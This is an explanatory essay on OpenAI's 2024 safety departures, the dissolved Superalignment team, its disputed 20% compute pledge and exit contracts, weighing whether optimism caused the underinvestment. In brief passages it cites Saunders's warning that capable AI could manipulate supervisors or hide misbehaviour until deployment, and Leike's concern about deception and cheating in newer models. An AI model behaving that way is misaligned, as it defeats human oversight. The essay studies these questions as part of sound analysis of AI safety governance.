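# Did optimism erode safety investment at OpenAI? The safety departures of 2024

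## Who left OpenAI's safety teams in 2024, and what did they say?

Many of OpenAI's AI safety researchers left the company in 2024. That May, OpenAI also dissolved its Superalignment team, which it had set up ten months earlier to study how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Writers who think optimism about AI safety makes laboratories complacent often cite these events. Whether the events support that view depends first on who left and the reasons they gave.

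### Alignment, AGI and the Superalignment team

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI is an AI system about as capable as a person across most intellectual work. In 2019 OpenAI restructured so it could raise money from investors, but the non-profit's board kept control, including the power to dismiss the chief executive.

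Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when it is more capable than they are, which is the hard part. As Saunders (2024) told the US Senate in his *Written Testimony*, human supervisors train current systems by rewarding them when they appear to be doing the right thing. This method works only as long as the supervisors can tell whether the system is actually doing the right thing. A more capable system might find new ways to manipulate them, or hide its misbehaviour until the developer deploys it.

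OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 to find alignment methods that would still work on AI systems more capable than the people supervising them. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, who had run the company's alignment research. The company gave them four years and promised them a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that in December 2023 the team published experiments in which a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one, a small-scale stand-in for people supervising a more capable system.

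### The dismissal of Sam Altman

Sutskever, one of the team's two leaders, had stopped working there by the time that paper came out. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. OpenAI (2023) announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal and told Altman about it. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter calling for Altman's return, including Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI a year later. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Sutskever said that he deeply regretted his part and also signed a letter for reinstatement, and Altman returned within days.

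Most of the evidence suggests that Sutskever and Altman's fight was over trust rather than safety. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that a breakdown in trust had led to the dismissal, and that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Fortune (2024) reported that the firm also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". A company's summary of a review of its own chief executive is weak evidence, and this one is weaker because the review produced no written report, as Tech Brew relates from a *New Yorker* investigation.

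But two of the directors who dismissed Altman gave a similar account under oath in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial. Helen Toner said there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, according to Fortune (2026). Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying", as Reuters reported in *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He confirmed in a deposition that he had put this evidence in a 52-page memo and sent it to the independent directors (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, October 2025). He also said that conduct like Altman's was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI. His objection was that Altman could not be relied on, rather than that the board thought the safety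 budget was too small.

Sutskever gave up his board seat and, according to Kahn's sources, never returned to work. According to some reports, he co-led the Superalignment team remotely, but the same sources denied this. If they are right, Leike ran the team alone for its last six months.

### May 2024

On Tuesday 14 May 2024, a day after OpenAI had shown its new model GPT-4o, Sutskever announced that he was leaving. He declared himself confident that the company's AGI would be "both safe and beneficial", and said that he was going to a project of personal meaning to him. Leike followed within hours with a post that read "I resigned". Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*, reported both exits the next morning. (Kahn's article, a week later, puts Leike's resignation on the Friday, which is the day he explained it.)

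Leike explained his resignation on 17 May in a series of posts on X. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about "the company's core priorities for quite some time" and that they had finally reached a breaking point (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*).

He then said he thought much more of the company's effort should go into getting ready for the next generations of models, through work on security, monitoring, preparedness, adversarial robustness (a model's resistance to deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), alignment, confidentiality and the effects of AI on society. He feared OpenAI was not on course to get these right. Much of this work lay outside his own team's job, so his complaint was about more than his own budget.

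He said little about that budget and gave no figures. He wrote that for "the past few months" his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute, the processing power needed to train and study models. The sentence that newspapers picked up covers a longer period. Over "the past years", he wrote, "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". By his account, then, the compute shortage was recent, but the decline in safety culture began before the board crisis and perhaps before the Superalignment team existed.

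Leike ended by telling the staff to "feel the AGI", an in-house phrase for taking the prospect seriously, and to act with the gravity their work called for. He wrote that they could "ship" a change of culture, as they would ship a product. He did not urge anyone else to leave, and he did not name Altman. He also did not write that OpenAI's leaders expected alignment to be easy, which matters if the thread is used as evidence about optimism. Altman answered the same day that Leike was "right we have a lot more to do", as Silicon UK reported in *Former OpenAI Executive Raises Safety Concerns* (2024). He and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a longer reply on the Saturday.

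Meanwhile, OpenAI told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the group and moving them to other work. The company told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group "more deeply across its research efforts" (*OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist's Exit*, 2024). There is a real argument for doing this, which is that safety work should not be isolated from other work. Axios noted in *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) that Google and Meta had also spread safety staff across their companies for this reason. Critics replied that a dedicated team is the surest way to get safety work resources and influence over decisions.

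### The other departures

Leike resigned over OpenAI's priorities and said so. The others who left that year did so for varied reasons, and it would be an overstatement to count every departure as a protest.

Two former employees said they had lost trust. One was Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher who left in April. He told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI". By June he was blunter, telling the *New York Times* that the company's people were "recklessly racing to be the first there", as quoted in Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

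Kokotajlo also refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI, which he would have had to do to keep his vested equity, the share of the company that he had already earned. He was still bound by the confidentiality he had promised on joining. In an online discussion that a user called simeon_c had started about compensating him, he put the equity at about 85% of his family's net worth. He confirmed to another user that this meant giving up $85 for every $15 the family would have left. He explained that he wanted to stay free to criticise the company later, though he was not yet sure what he would want to say. People seldom accept a loss of that size over a passing grievance, so his stated motive deserves more weight than most.

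William Saunders, who worked at OpenAI for three years, including on the Superalignment team, resigned in February 2024 and answered "no comment" when asked why. On 17 September, he told a Senate subcommittee that he had "lost faith that by themselves they will make responsible decisions about AGI". Drawing on his time at the company, he testified that OpenAI had pioneered parts of the testing of models for dangerous abilities but had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". He said that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He also said that the Superalignment team's leaders and many of its key researchers had resigned after a struggle for resources. He predicted that OpenAI would not be ready in time for AGI, which he thought could plausibly arrive in three years.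 He said the incentive to develop fast affects the whole industry, not only OpenAI.

OpenAI reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, another member of the team, for leaking information. Because he did not resign, his departure does not show that he would have left over the company's safety work.

Several people gave other kinds of reasons for leaving. Cullen O'Keefe, who had worked on law and policy, left to direct research at the Institute for Law & AI. John Schulman, a co-founder, said he wanted to concentrate on alignment research. Judging by his May 2024 statement, Sutskever also belongs in this group, but his testimony two years later showed that the statement had left out most of his opinion of Altman.

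Brundage is the best documented of this group. He had been at OpenAI for over six years and advised its executives and board on AGI readiness, meaning the ability to develop, release and govern increasingly capable systems safely. When he announced his exit in October 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had placed increasingly restrictive limits on what he could publish. His own account, *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, is milder. He thought some review of publications was reasonable in industry and had helped write OpenAI's rules, but for him "the constraints have become too much". He also wanted to be independent, and to be seen as independent, when he wrote about AI policy, and he felt he had already told OpenAI's leaders most of what he had to say.

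The most widely quoted sentence in his post said that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", and that the world isn't either. He added that OpenAI's leaders would not dispute this, and that whether they are on track to be ready when the time comes is a separate question. He praised the company for increasing its investment in safety culture and advised most people who could work there to do so. Going by what he wrote, he did not leave in protest. He may have been tactful to avoid scaring careful people away from OpenAI, but nothing in the post proves it.

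After Brundage left, OpenAI broke up his AGI Readiness team. Its economists moved under the company's new chief economist, the others went to various teams, and some projects passed to a new Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam, which OpenAI later disbanded too, as Platformer revealed in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with Brundage, left soon afterwards, partly because of the reorganisation and partly because she was worried. She told colleagues that after his departure and the end of the team, she could no longer see a place at the company for policy research that takes the prospect of transformative AI seriously. She thanked OpenAI for having supported that work. She also wrote that some of the past year's changes had unsettled her, and asked those who stayed to consider that the current approach to safety might not be enough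 for far more powerful systems.

Many others left without giving a public reason. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) in August that nearly half of the staff who had once worked on long-term risks were gone. Their silence would be hard to interpret at any company, and OpenAI's exit contracts made it harder.

### The non-disparagement agreements

A non-disparagement agreement is a contract in which a departing employee promises not to criticise the company. Many OpenAI employees earned more in equity than in salary, and the papers they signed on joining required them to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving or lose even their vested equity. A general release ordinarily only waives claims against the other party, and few people gave the requirement much thought. But the document OpenAI gave them when they left also forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or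 even to acknowledge that the agreement existed, according to Vox's first report, of 17 May 2024 (quoted in Willison, 2024).

Five days later Vox published the documents. In two cases OpenAI had given the former employee seven days to sign, and it resisted when people asked for more time to find a lawyer. OpenAI sent one man who refused to sign a second set of papers, this time threatening to exclude him from the sales it occasionally arranges for staff to sell their equity. He would have kept his equity but, because OpenAI is a private company, he would have had no other way to sell it.

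Under such terms, a person who left quietly might have been content, indifferent, or furious but bound by contract, and could not say which. Friendly farewells are weaker evidence for the same reason. Saunders's case shows how misleading an initial silence can be, whatever the reason for his. But the contracts do not show that silence was hidden protest, because they also bound people who had no complaint.

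Altman apologised on 18 May. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision, though he should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. Company documents cast doubt on these accounts. Kwon signed a separation letter that made vested equity conditional on signing, and Altman signed incorporation papers in April 2023 that gave the company wide powers to cancel equity or block its sale. Altman may not have read every clause, but OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses had got there without his knowledge. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to its rival Anthropic, stated in a 2025 court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew (quoted in Fortune,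 2025).

OpenAI changed its exit terms on 23 May, when it wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. It dropped the non-disparagement clause from those papers and released most past staff from it, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Because the promise covered people who had refused to sign, Kokotajlo stood to keep the equity he had been ready to lose. Former employees' silence after that date is somewhat easier to interpret, though they still had confidentiality duties, and Vox pointed out that OpenAI had not yet promised to let its critics take part in future sales of equity.

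On 4 June a group of current and former employees of leading AI companies, including Saunders, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The letter asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to set up an anonymous channel for staff to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. It also asked them to let employees voice concerns openly as long as they protect trade secrets, and not to punish those who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. The signatories hoped the risks could be "adequately mitigated", but wrote that companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", which they saw as the obstacle.

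In July, whistleblowers from OpenAI alleged in a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that the company's agreements had been illegally restrictive. Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, wrote to Altman on 1 August asking for the revised contracts and a record of every request employees had made since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities.

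## Did OpenAI give safety the resources it had promised?

Leike and Saunders both described a struggle for resources, but neither put a figure on it. The only public figure is the 20% of its compute that OpenAI promised in July 2023 for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. That promise is vaguer than it looks, so whether the company fell short depends on how one reads it.

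### The wording of the 20% pledge

OpenAI made the pledge twice in *Introducing Superalignment*, its announcement of 5 July 2023. When introducing the new team at the top, it pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it gave the same percentage but added a period of four years, and described the purpose as "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". Most people would take "this effort" to mean the team. But in the longer passage, OpenAI also called the team its "chief basic research bet" and added that "we expect many teams to contribute", both in developing new methods and in scaling them up.

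Leike gave more detail that month in two podcast interviews. In Filan's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), he explained that "secured to date" meant all the compute OpenAI could already use plus everything it had ordered, so later orders would not add to the total. When Filan asked whether alignment would keep the same proportion as OpenAI acquired more, Leike said it depended on how things went. He said OpenAI had picked 20% because it was large enough to show that the company was serious, while a much larger share would have made people doubt that it could still train state-of-the-art models. He did not know how much compute the work would need, and thought it might be much less or much more than 20%.

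Some people understood the pledge to be larger than it was. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, said in its newsletter that the team came "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". This wording implies that OpenAI had pledged a share of all its compute, and that the whole share would go to one team.

The announcement also left open how much compute OpenAI would provide in each of the four years, which run to July 2027. A person familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never learned whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or perhaps 1% or 2% for three years and then most of the compute in the fourth.

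### What the team received

Kahn's investigation, which Fortune published four days after Leike explained his resignation, is still the most detailed account of the team's compute. About six people familiar with the team's work all told Kahn that it never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI reviews its compute budgets every quarter, and the Superalignment team received only an ordinary quarterly allocation, which was far smaller. Researchers can request extra, or "flex", compute between budget meetings, but the sources said that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. One source said the shortage had held up the team's more ambitious ideas.

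The sources all agreed that there was a shortfall, but they disagreed about when it began. Five said that it got worse after the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, which fits Leike's complaint about "the past few months". One said that the team had been short of compute from the outset, in July. If so, Sutskever's break with Altman in November cannot have caused the shortage.

The six sources spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs or their equity, and OpenAI's exit contracts made that fear reasonable. Their matching accounts are decent evidence about a group of roughly 25 people. They were well placed to know how much compute the team got, but they might not have heard if other parts of OpenAI were using compute on aligning superintelligence. Under the longer wording of the pledge, that compute would count.

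Aschenbrenner made a similar charge under his own name. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, recorded soon after Sutskever and Leike left, he said, "There was a decision to not keep that commitment." He said OpenAI had used the pledge to recruit people, and had made it because it recognised that something else, such as a new product, would always seem more urgent than long-term safety research. In his view, that was what happened. He thought people could reasonably debate how much compute the team needed, but he objected that OpenAI had made a public promise and not kept it.

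The 2023 announcement lists Aschenbrenner as a contributor, so he was close to the matter, but he was not a neutral witness. He disputes that he leaked anything sensitive, and told Patel that OpenAI had cited his internal memo on its weak security as a major reason for firing him. He gave no compute figures and did not name who made the decision. He also mentioned press reports about the pledge, so it is hard to tell how much of his account is first-hand.

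The first figure for the team's share came out in April 2026, when a *New Yorker* investigation reported, according to Tech Brew, that the team got around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware. This report also relies on unnamed insiders, some of whom may have spoken to Kahn two years earlier. If the figure is a share of chips, the team's share of computing power would be even smaller, because older chips do less work.

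### A worked example

The schedule makes a large difference, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could supply 100 units of processing a year, and the company's total compute then doubled every year, to 200, 400 and 800 units. The table gives the share of that growing total that would go to aligning superintelligence under each schedule the team's members had to guess between.

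| Compute for aligning superintelligence | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% | about 0.6% |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 units | 1% | 0.5% | 0.25% | about 2.1% |

A team that received 1% to 2% of total compute in the first year would have had 1 or 2 units, well short of 5 and far short of 20. But that amount fits the schedule in the last row, under which OpenAI provides most of the promised compute at the end. By then the company has grown so much that about 2% of its fourth-year compute would cover the rest of the pledge.

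The pledge can plausibly be read as letting OpenAI provide most of the compute late. Leike said in his other interview, with Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that none of the team's methods was yet ready to run at scale. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research and then run it on a great deal of compute, so its heaviest compute use would come later. But Leike had also told Filan he was optimistic that the team could get even more than 20% if it found a good use for it. A late schedule does not explain why OpenAI would turn down requests from a team that was still far below its share and had experiments waiting. And since OpenAI dissolved the team within the first year, any large amount of compute provided in the fourth year would have to go to somebody else.

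The table also shows how little the pledge guaranteed. A company that supplied 5 units every year would keep the pledge even as the share going to this work fell from 5% to about 0.6%. A falling share therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the pledge, and OpenAI could have kept it without safety work keeping up with the company.

### OpenAI's reply to the senators

On 22 July 2024 five US senators, including Brian Schatz of Hawaii, sent Altman twelve questions about safety and employment practices. They first asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research. If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was dedicating. The senators left out the words "secured to date", which had limited OpenAI's 2023 pledge, so an unqualified yes would have promised more than the company originally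 had.

Kwon replied for OpenAI on 31 July that the company had committed at least 20% of the compute it had secured to AI safety "over a multi-year period", and that it continued to uphold this commitment. He wrote that the pledge "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", not just to one team. NDTV (2024) reported that Altman posted much the same thing the next day, though he wrote of "at least 20% of the computing resources" and, like the senators, didn't mention that the pledge covered only compute already secured.

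Kwon was right that the pledge was not for one team. The announcement had said that many teams would contribute, and Leike had made the same point before there was any dispute. When Wiblin suggested that the new team might have about the most compute per person, Leike rejected that framing and said the compute was for solving the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team". For example, his researchers might develop a method, and another team good at scaling things up might then use much of the compute.

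Kwon's claim that all "safety efforts" count is much harder to reconcile with the 2023 text. OpenAI pledged the compute to aligning superintelligence, and the same announcement described the new team's research as "in addition to existing work" on making current models such as ChatGPT safer and on limiting misuse, disinformation, bias and other risks. Leike told Filan that probably more than a hundred people across many teams were working on aligning current models, at a time when his own team had about 20. If all of that work counts, OpenAI could meet much of the pledge with work that it was already doing and that its products needed anyway.

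Kwon's reading also doesn't explain the refusals. Even if many teams were meant to share the 20%, one would expect a good part of it to go to the team that OpenAI had called its chief bet.

Settling the question would require knowing how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, how much it has since spent under the pledge, and on what work. OpenAI does not appear to have published this information. Kwon's answer on the pledge gave no amounts. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes the company's risk assessments, outside testing and security measures, and mentions a $10 million safety fund connected with an industry body that OpenAI helped to found, but it gives no compute figure and does not mention the 20% pledge. The update dealt with promises that companies had made at international AI summits, so OpenAI had no duty to raise the pledge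 there, but it does not seem to have published a fuller account since.

### The loss of staff

OpenAI also lost safety researchers. Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) gives the numbers behind Kokotajlo's "nearly half". About 30 people at the company had been working on AGI safety, but after months of departures only about 16 were left by late August. Kokotajlo said the departures weren't coordinated and attributed them to "people sort of individually giving up". Besides Kokotajlo, the article names ten people who had left, including Collin Burns, who had led work on whether models trained on easy tasks behave as intended on harder ones.

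The estimate is an insider's tally, not a company statistic. Kokotajlo had left in April, so he was counting the later exits from outside, and he said he could not speak for everyone's reasons. He counted only people whose concern was keeping a future AGI from causing a catastrophe. His starting figure of 30 is not much larger than the 25 or so people who were still on the Superalignment team when OpenAI disbanded it. If the hundred or more people whom Leike had described as working on current models are included, the same 14 departures come to roughly a tenth of the combined group. Kokotajlo acknowledged that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work. The article does not make clear whether his 16 included any new recruits.

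OpenAI's spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record of "providing the most capable and safest AI systems" and believed in its scientific approach to risk. The spokesperson agreed that "rigorous debate" about the risks was crucial. In the statement, the spokesperson did not dispute Kokotajlo's numbers or offer others. OpenAI could easily have corrected the numbers if they were badly wrong, so they are probably about right for the group he had in mind.

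### Did safety spending fall?

The documents show what OpenAI promised, that it dissolved the team ten months later, and that it later described the promise more broadly than it had in 2023. The evidence that the team got far less than 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders refused its requests, comes mostly from anonymous sources. Leike and Aschenbrenner support them on the record, but only in general terms. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute the whole company has spent on aligning superintelligence, and the four years don't end until July 2027, so OpenAI could still claim to be on schedule.

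It is also unknown whether spending on alignment fell or only grew more slowly than OpenAI did. Wiblin had relayed a similar question to Leike from a sceptical listener, who asked whether the company was increasing its investment in capabilities much more. Leike replied that the right comparison was with OpenAI's earlier investments in alignment, and that the pledge was an increase of "a lot more" than three times over those.

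His remark allows a rough check, using the invented units from the table. If he meant 5 units a year, alignment had been getting less than 1.7 units before the pledge, and a team with 1 or 2 units had about as much as its predecessors. If he meant 20 units a year, alignment could have been getting as many as 6 units before the pledge, and 1 or 2 units might be a deep cut. The reported 1% to 2% is compatible with either.

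The Superalignment team grew from about 20 people in July 2023 to about 25 in May 2024, even after several departures, though Leike had hoped for 30 by the end of 2023. The steep fall in headcount that Kokotajlo described includes people who left after OpenAI broke up the team.

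## Was optimism the cause?

If OpenAI gave alignment research much less than it had promised, it is still unclear why. Its leaders may have stopped funding the research because they grew confident that alignment would work out. But commercial pressure, a shortage of chips, office politics or an honest disagreement about research could also have caused the shortfall.

### The complacency argument

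The argument is that leaders come to think alignment is tractable, meaning that a reasonable effort will probably solve it, so they see less value in extra safety work and give it less compute, staff and time.

Each link needs its own evidence. Memos, forecasts or testimony from the people who set the compute budgets could show that leaders changed their minds, provided they date from before the Superalignment team was turned down. Evidence that leaders thought more of the team's work would make little difference could show that they valued it less. Showing that this judgement decided the budget would require ruling out that the team would have lost the compute anyway, for instance to a product that needed it.

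In theory, the weakest step is from thinking the safety problem is tractable to placing less value on extra safety work. The value of that work depends on how much it would reduce the risk, and money can't always reduce a high risk. In a made-up example, a pessimist might put the chance of catastrophe at 50% and think that doubling the safety budget would lower it to 49%, while an optimist might put it at 10% and think the same money would lower it to 2%. The optimist expects the money to do eight times as much good. Only someone who thinks the risk will stay small whatever the company spends has a reason to cut spending. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, as writing that risk is "very elastic to how much people try".

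Still, people sometimes reason the way the argument describes. Transformer reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he thought current strategies would be enough and saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. But he was deciding about his own career, with no product launch competing for his time, and he had seen two more years of evidence than anyone at OpenAI had in 2023.

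### What "optimism" can mean

People who call OpenAI's leaders optimistic may have any of three beliefs in mind, and these have different effects on a budget.

One optimistic belief is that alignment is solvable. This belief does not imply how much work the solution will take, and in 2023 OpenAI used it to argue for a large effort. OpenAI told the researchers it hoped to recruit, "We believe this is a tractable machine learning problem."

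Another belief is that developers can fix faults as they appear. Garriga-Alonso relies on this when he writes that "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He expects smooth progress, with no single new model giving its owner a decisive advantage. Someone who thinks like this will want good testing and monitoring of each model, but will see less need to prepare years ahead for systems that nobody has built. This belief threatened the Superalignment team most of the three, because preparing for such systems was the team's whole job.

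The third is that the benefits of AI justify speed. Even someone who thinks alignment is very hard can believe this, and so have a reason to put products first.

### The order of events

If optimism led OpenAI's leaders to neglect alignment, it should have come before the neglect, but their public statements were most hopeful afterward.

In 2023 OpenAI publicly warned about the dangers of AI. Its roadmap, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, described serious risks as well as the promise of abundance. In May Altman signed a one-line statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority". In July, when OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, it wrote that it had no way of controlling a superintelligent system, that its current techniques "will not scale to superintelligence", and that superintelligence could lead to human extinction. Yet the team's reported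 compute shortage began that same year.

Altman published his very hopeful essay "The Gentle Singularity" in June 2025, more than a year after OpenAI had dissolved the team. He wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building superintelligence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objected that Altman was trying to convince readers that all would be well when "the default is for everything to be not fine". Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) took the essay's thesis to be that "AI is all upside". That is a little unfair, since Altman listed solving the alignment problem as a first step, but his tone had plainly changed since 2023. The change came much too late to have caused a shortage of compute in 2023 or 2024, so the simplest version of the complacency argument fails.

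Optimism about solving alignment might have contributed, but it can't by itself explain why OpenAI refused the compute it had promised. The company held this belief both when it made the promise and when it refused the compute. In July 2023 OpenAI called itself "optimistic that a focused, concerted effort can solve this problem", and The New Atlantis described Altman that year as optimistic about solving alignment.

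Public statements are also a poor guide to what executives privately think. A grave tone helps an AI company recruit safety researchers and reassure lawmakers, and a hopeful one helps it raise money. Farrow and Marantz (2026) write in their *New Yorker* investigation, *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*, that Altman's rhetoric has helped sustain one of the fastest cash burns of any start-up. In a 2024 blog post, for example, he predicted that triumphs such as fixing the climate and establishing a space colony would "eventually become commonplace". They also report that Sutskever, in a memo to the board, seemed worried about entrusting AI to someone who "just tells people what they want to hear". If that describes Altman fairly, his 2023 warnings and his 2025 cheerfulness are both weak evidence of his beliefs. He might have been privately relaxed about alignment all along, but showing that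 would require private documents.

Farrow and Marantz also report that Sutskever had used the phrase "Feel the AGI" to caution colleagues about the risks. After Altman's return in November 2023, it became a cheerful slogan about future abundance, and OpenAI put it on plaques and merchandise. According to most of Kahn's sources, the team's compute problems also got worse after Altman's return. This is weak evidence that a more optimistic mood caused those problems, because Altman's return changed many other things at once, and Leike was still using the phrase as a warning when he left.

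### Leike's optimism

Leike is a useful test of whether optimism leads people to do less about safety, because he has been openly optimistic for years.

In December 2022, while running alignment research at OpenAI, Jan Leike published *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, which gave five reasons. First, AI had developed in a more favourable direction than the field once expected, when it thought AGI would be built from agents trained in games, which would have known little about human values. Second, his goal was modest, because he only needed to align a system good enough to take alignment research further. Third, evaluating work is easier than producing it. Fourth, researchers could improve their methods step by step and measure the results. Fifth, language models would become smart enough to do useful alignment research. But he added that "there is still so much to do", and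 that developers must always carry the burden of proving a new system sufficiently aligned.

When OpenAI made the 20% pledge seven months later, Leike called it "the largest investment in alignment ever made", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023). He thought it probably exceeded everything humanity had spent on alignment research before then. His optimism did not make him content with less investment, and ten months later he resigned because he thought OpenAI was doing too little.

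Leike moved to Anthropic, where he still combines the two. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026) he recalls that early in 2025 he was nervous enough about deception and cheating in newer models to write an internal memo, which "didn't age well". Within six months, Anthropic's models had improved greatly on tests in which one AI system tries to draw misbehaviour out of another. OpenAI's and Google's models had improved too. By January 2026 Leike was more optimistic about alignment than he had ever been. He nevertheless wrote that a solvable problem is not necessarily a solved one, and called the alignment of systems whose actions people can no longer understand "an unsolved problem".

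Aschenbrenner, who later joined Leike's team, made a similar argument in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023). He thought the problem was solvable but warned that far fewer people were working on it than outsiders imagined.

Optimism did not lead to neglect in these cases, but it may in others. Leike and Aschenbrenner worked on alignment, so they had good reason to conclude that it needed resources. An executive who has to divide the same chips among many teams may be tempted to take "solvable" to mean that somebody will solve the problem without his help.

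### Rival explanations

The evidence is strongest for commercial pressure, and it predates the Superalignment team. In 2019, while OpenAI was negotiating an investment from Microsoft, Dario Amodei, then a safety leader at OpenAI, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The first was to keep a clause in OpenAI's charter that committed it to stop competing with a rival that came closer to building AGI safely, and to help that rival instead. Altman agreed. Amodei then found that the deal let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with such a rival, according to the *New Yorker* passages quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #16*. The account draws on the notes of Amodei, who now runs a competitor, Anthropic, but if it is right, OpenAI weakened a safety commitment for money in 2019, four years before the 20% pledge.

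In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, the law professor Salib (2024) inferred the profit motive by ruling out other explanations. He first considered whether the Superalignment team had become obsolete, because OpenAI had solved alignment or learned that it would never build anything dangerous. He found this implausible because Leike and Sutskever left when they could easily have moved to well-paid work on making AI more capable.

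That is a good argument against obsolescence. Salib is less convincing on the possibility that OpenAI's leaders had changed their minds about the danger. He replied that disbanding the team after ten months would be "wildly irresponsible" however much they had learned. That may be true, but the leaders could have acted irresponsibly, and the complacency argument is that they changed their minds too hastily.

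Commercial pressure doesn't explain everything either. ChatGPT had been out for seven months when OpenAI pledged the compute, so the company was already under much the same pressure that supposedly led it to break the pledge.

Scarce chips are part of the answer. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports Brockman's 2026 testimony that OpenAI's founders realised in 2017 that compute was what they "most needed to grow". When teams want more chips than the company has, some have to go without. But scarcity doesn't explain why OpenAI so often refused compute to a team whose work the 20% pledge covered. Explaining that requires looking at the leaders' priorities.

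Sutskever's loss of influence fits the timing best. According to Kahn's sources, he was the only person on the team with enough political capital to argue successfully for its compute, and he stopped working at OpenAI in November 2023. This would explain why the shortage got worse, but not any shortage before then. It also doesn't explain why the team needed a powerful advocate to get compute that OpenAI had publicly promised.

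There was also a disagreement about which research was useful. In their reply to Leike, Altman and Brockman called for "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about making future ones safe. Some outsiders saw merit in bringing the two groups of researchers together. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes argued that doing so might help, but granted that critics had good reason to doubt the new structure would give safety enough priority.

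John Schulman's account supports the view that OpenAI's leaders valued some alignment research. When he left for Anthropic in August 2024, he wrote that he was "not leaving due to lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI" and that its leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joins rival Anthropic* (2024). He was in a position to know, since Futurism reports that he already led alignment work for products such as ChatGPT and took over the lead safety role after Leike resigned. There is no strong reason to discount what he wrote, even though a departing co-founder may be polite, because OpenAI had dropped its non-disparagement terms by then and he was joining a competitor.

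Schulman and Leike could both be right. OpenAI may have generously funded research that made ChatGPT behave well, Schulman's field, while refusing compute for research on systems that did not exist yet, Leike's field. A company would do this if it cared mainly about sales, because customers want well-behaved products, or if its leaders sincerely believed they could fix faults as they appeared. Both motives would produce nearly the same budget, so it might be impossible to tell them apart even with complete compute records.

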